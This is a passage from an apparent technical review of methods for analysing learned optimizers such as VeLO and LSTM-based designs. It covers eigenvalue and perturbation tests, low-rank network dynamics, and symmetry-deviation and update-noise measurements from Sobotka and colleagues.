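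Each product now requires extra passes through the target model, and flat directions of the loss slow the search further. A parameter direction with no curvature contributes a joint eigenvalue of exactly 1, because nothing pulls the parameter back. Separating an unstable eigenvalue of 1.001 from many eigenvalues near 1 takes about 700 power-iteration steps for each halving of the error. For models of this size, rescaling the updates and watching for a loss spike tests stability with much less computation.

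### Optimizers that never settle

VeLO's inputs include the fraction of training completed, so its LSTM never receives constant inputs in a real run. Fixed points can still help if the inputs change slowly enough. A progress input typically takes 20% of the run to move through most of its range. In a 10,000-step run, that is 2,000 steps, which gives a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.99 ample time to follow the moving fixed point. In a 200-step run, it is only 40 steps, and the state would lag well behind.

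Minibatch gradients change quickly, so the Jacobian differs at every step. An alternative to linearising at a fixed point is to run two copies of the optimizer on the same recorded gradients, starting one from a slightly disturbed state. If the difference between their states shrinks from 0.001 to 0.00001 in 100 steps, it has shrunk by an average factor of 0.955 per step. This test requires no fixed point and works for any architecture. The result applies only to that sequence of gradients and that disturbance, so the analyst should repeat the test with other batches and disturbance directions.

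### Low-rank networks with many inputs

Restricting a large recurrent optimizer's recurrent weight matrix to a low rank could make it easier to analyse, but doesn't guarantee that its state will move in only a few dimensions. *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (Wan and Rosenbaum, 2026) shows that the state of a low-rank network can still move in many dimensions when the network receives many independent inputs.

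Their basic example is a linear network in continuous time with the connection matrix W = −10uuᵀ plus weak random connections, where u is a unit vector. The activity was about as high-dimensional as the random input, even though u is the dominant direction of the matrix. The activity varied least along u, where its variance was 132 times smaller than along a random direction.

This happens because feedback cancels most of the input along u. For slowly changing inputs, the response is (I − W)⁻¹ times the input, which divides the part along u by about 11. When Wan and Rosenbaum replaced uuᵀ with uvᵀ, where v is perpendicular to u, the activity became low-dimensional, with over 40% of the variance in one direction. In general, their condition for high-dimensional activity depends on whether the input directions of the dominant part of W overlap with its output directions.

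This result matters more for VeLO's design than for the 2021 design. In the linear approximation, a single gradient enters the state along one direction b. If the recurrent coupling has rank R, the driven state can reach at most R + 1 dimensions. The LSTM in VeLO receives dozens of inputs, so its state could occupy many more dimensions.

Wan and Rosenbaum also exclude networks with eigenvalues close to 1, which can produce low-dimensional activity in another way. Momentum depends on such eigenvalues, so slow modes may dominate an optimizer's state even when it has many inputs. The rank of the weights does not determine the state's dimension, so the analyst should measure it from states recorded during training.

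### Analysing the updates alone

The main alternative to all these methods is to ignore the optimizer's state and study its updates. Sobotka and colleagues did this for LSTM optimizers of the 2016 design. They meta-trained the optimizers on MNIST classifiers with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, which used sigmoid, leaky ReLU, or ReLU with batch normalisation. Meta-training consisted of 1,000 runs of up to 200 steps, split into 20-step segments. They compared the results with gradient descent with momentum, Adam and Lion, each with a tuned learning rate.

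Their main measurement is how far an optimizer's updates deviate from the symmetries of the target network. A softmax classifier's output depends only on the differences between its final biases, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves the loss unchanged. The components of the bias gradient must therefore sum to zero. For example, if the gradient is (0.6, −0.4, −0.2), gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the biases by (−0.06, 0.04, 0.02), which also sums to zero. A sign-based optimizer with a step of 0.1 changes them by (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the sum of these changes, 0.1, is its deviation from the symmetry.

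Leaky ReLU and batch normalisation have their own symmetries, which involve multiplying groups of weights by constants. The learned optimizers mostly deviated more than gradient descent and Adam on these symmetries too. The learned optimizers' deviations were largest at the start of training, when the loss fell fastest. Lion's deviations grew more gradually and reached higher values later.

The mechanisms in the 2021 study would produce such deviations as a side effect. Clipping the example gradient at 0.5 gives (0.5, −0.4, −0.2), which no longer adds up to zero, and using different learning rates for different parameters has the same effect. A large deviation therefore shows that the rule is not plain gradient descent, but it does not identify the mechanism.

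To test whether the deviations help, Sobotka and colleagues repeated meta-training with a penalty on them. The stronger the penalty, the more slowly the resulting optimizers reduced the loss. The researchers conclude that the freedom to break symmetries is important. However, they penalized the absolute size of the deviation, which an optimizer can halve by halving all its updates, so the slower training might only reflect smaller steps. Dividing the deviation by the length of the update would remove this confound, though the penalty would still discourage clipping and separate learning rates.

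A second experiment mixed the updates of Lion and gradient descent in varying proportions. As Lion's share rose, both the deviations and the performance increased. This is weak evidence about symmetry, because varying the mixture also changes the step size and the response to noise.

The learned optimizers partly resemble Lion. Both break symmetries strongly, and their updates vary more from batch to batch than Adam's. But Lion moves every parameter by the same amount, whereas the learned optimizers began with very large updates and gradually approached Adam's distribution of update sizes.

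To measure how much updates vary between batches, Sobotka and colleagues computed updates from 93 batches, subtracted their mean, formed the 93-by-93 matrix of their inner products, and found its largest eigenvalue by power iteration. This avoids building the full covariance matrix, which would have about 250 million entries for a classifier with 16,000 parameters, so the method also works for larger models. The eigenvalue grows with the square of the update size, so optimizers that take larger steps score higher even if their relative noise is the same. Dividing it by the average squared length of the updates would make the comparison fairer.

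Updates can also give a sign of failure. After about 500 steps, well beyond the 200 used in meta-training, the loss began to rise on two of the three kinds of classifier, and the noise in the updates became more heavy-tailed at the same time. The estimated tail index is 2 for a normal distribution and smaller for heavier tails, but it also depends on preprocessing. Standardising the images lowered it by about 0.4.

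Output-based analysis needs no access to the optimizer's state, so researchers have used it on much larger optimizers. *Training more effective learned optimizers* reports that optimizers meta-trained on thousands of tasks regularised training and adapted to the batch size and to the target network's width. Metz and colleagues found that on small transformers, VeLO could use batches about ten times as large as the baselines could before its performance suffered, but they saw no such advantage on a model with 100 million parameters.

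Several mechanisms could explain such findings. For example, the large early updates in Sobotka and colleagues' experiments could come from the LSTM's starting state or from large early gradients. Feeding gradients recorded late in a run to a fresh copy of the optimizer would distinguish between these causes. If its updates still start out unusually large for gradients of that size, the starting state is responsible.
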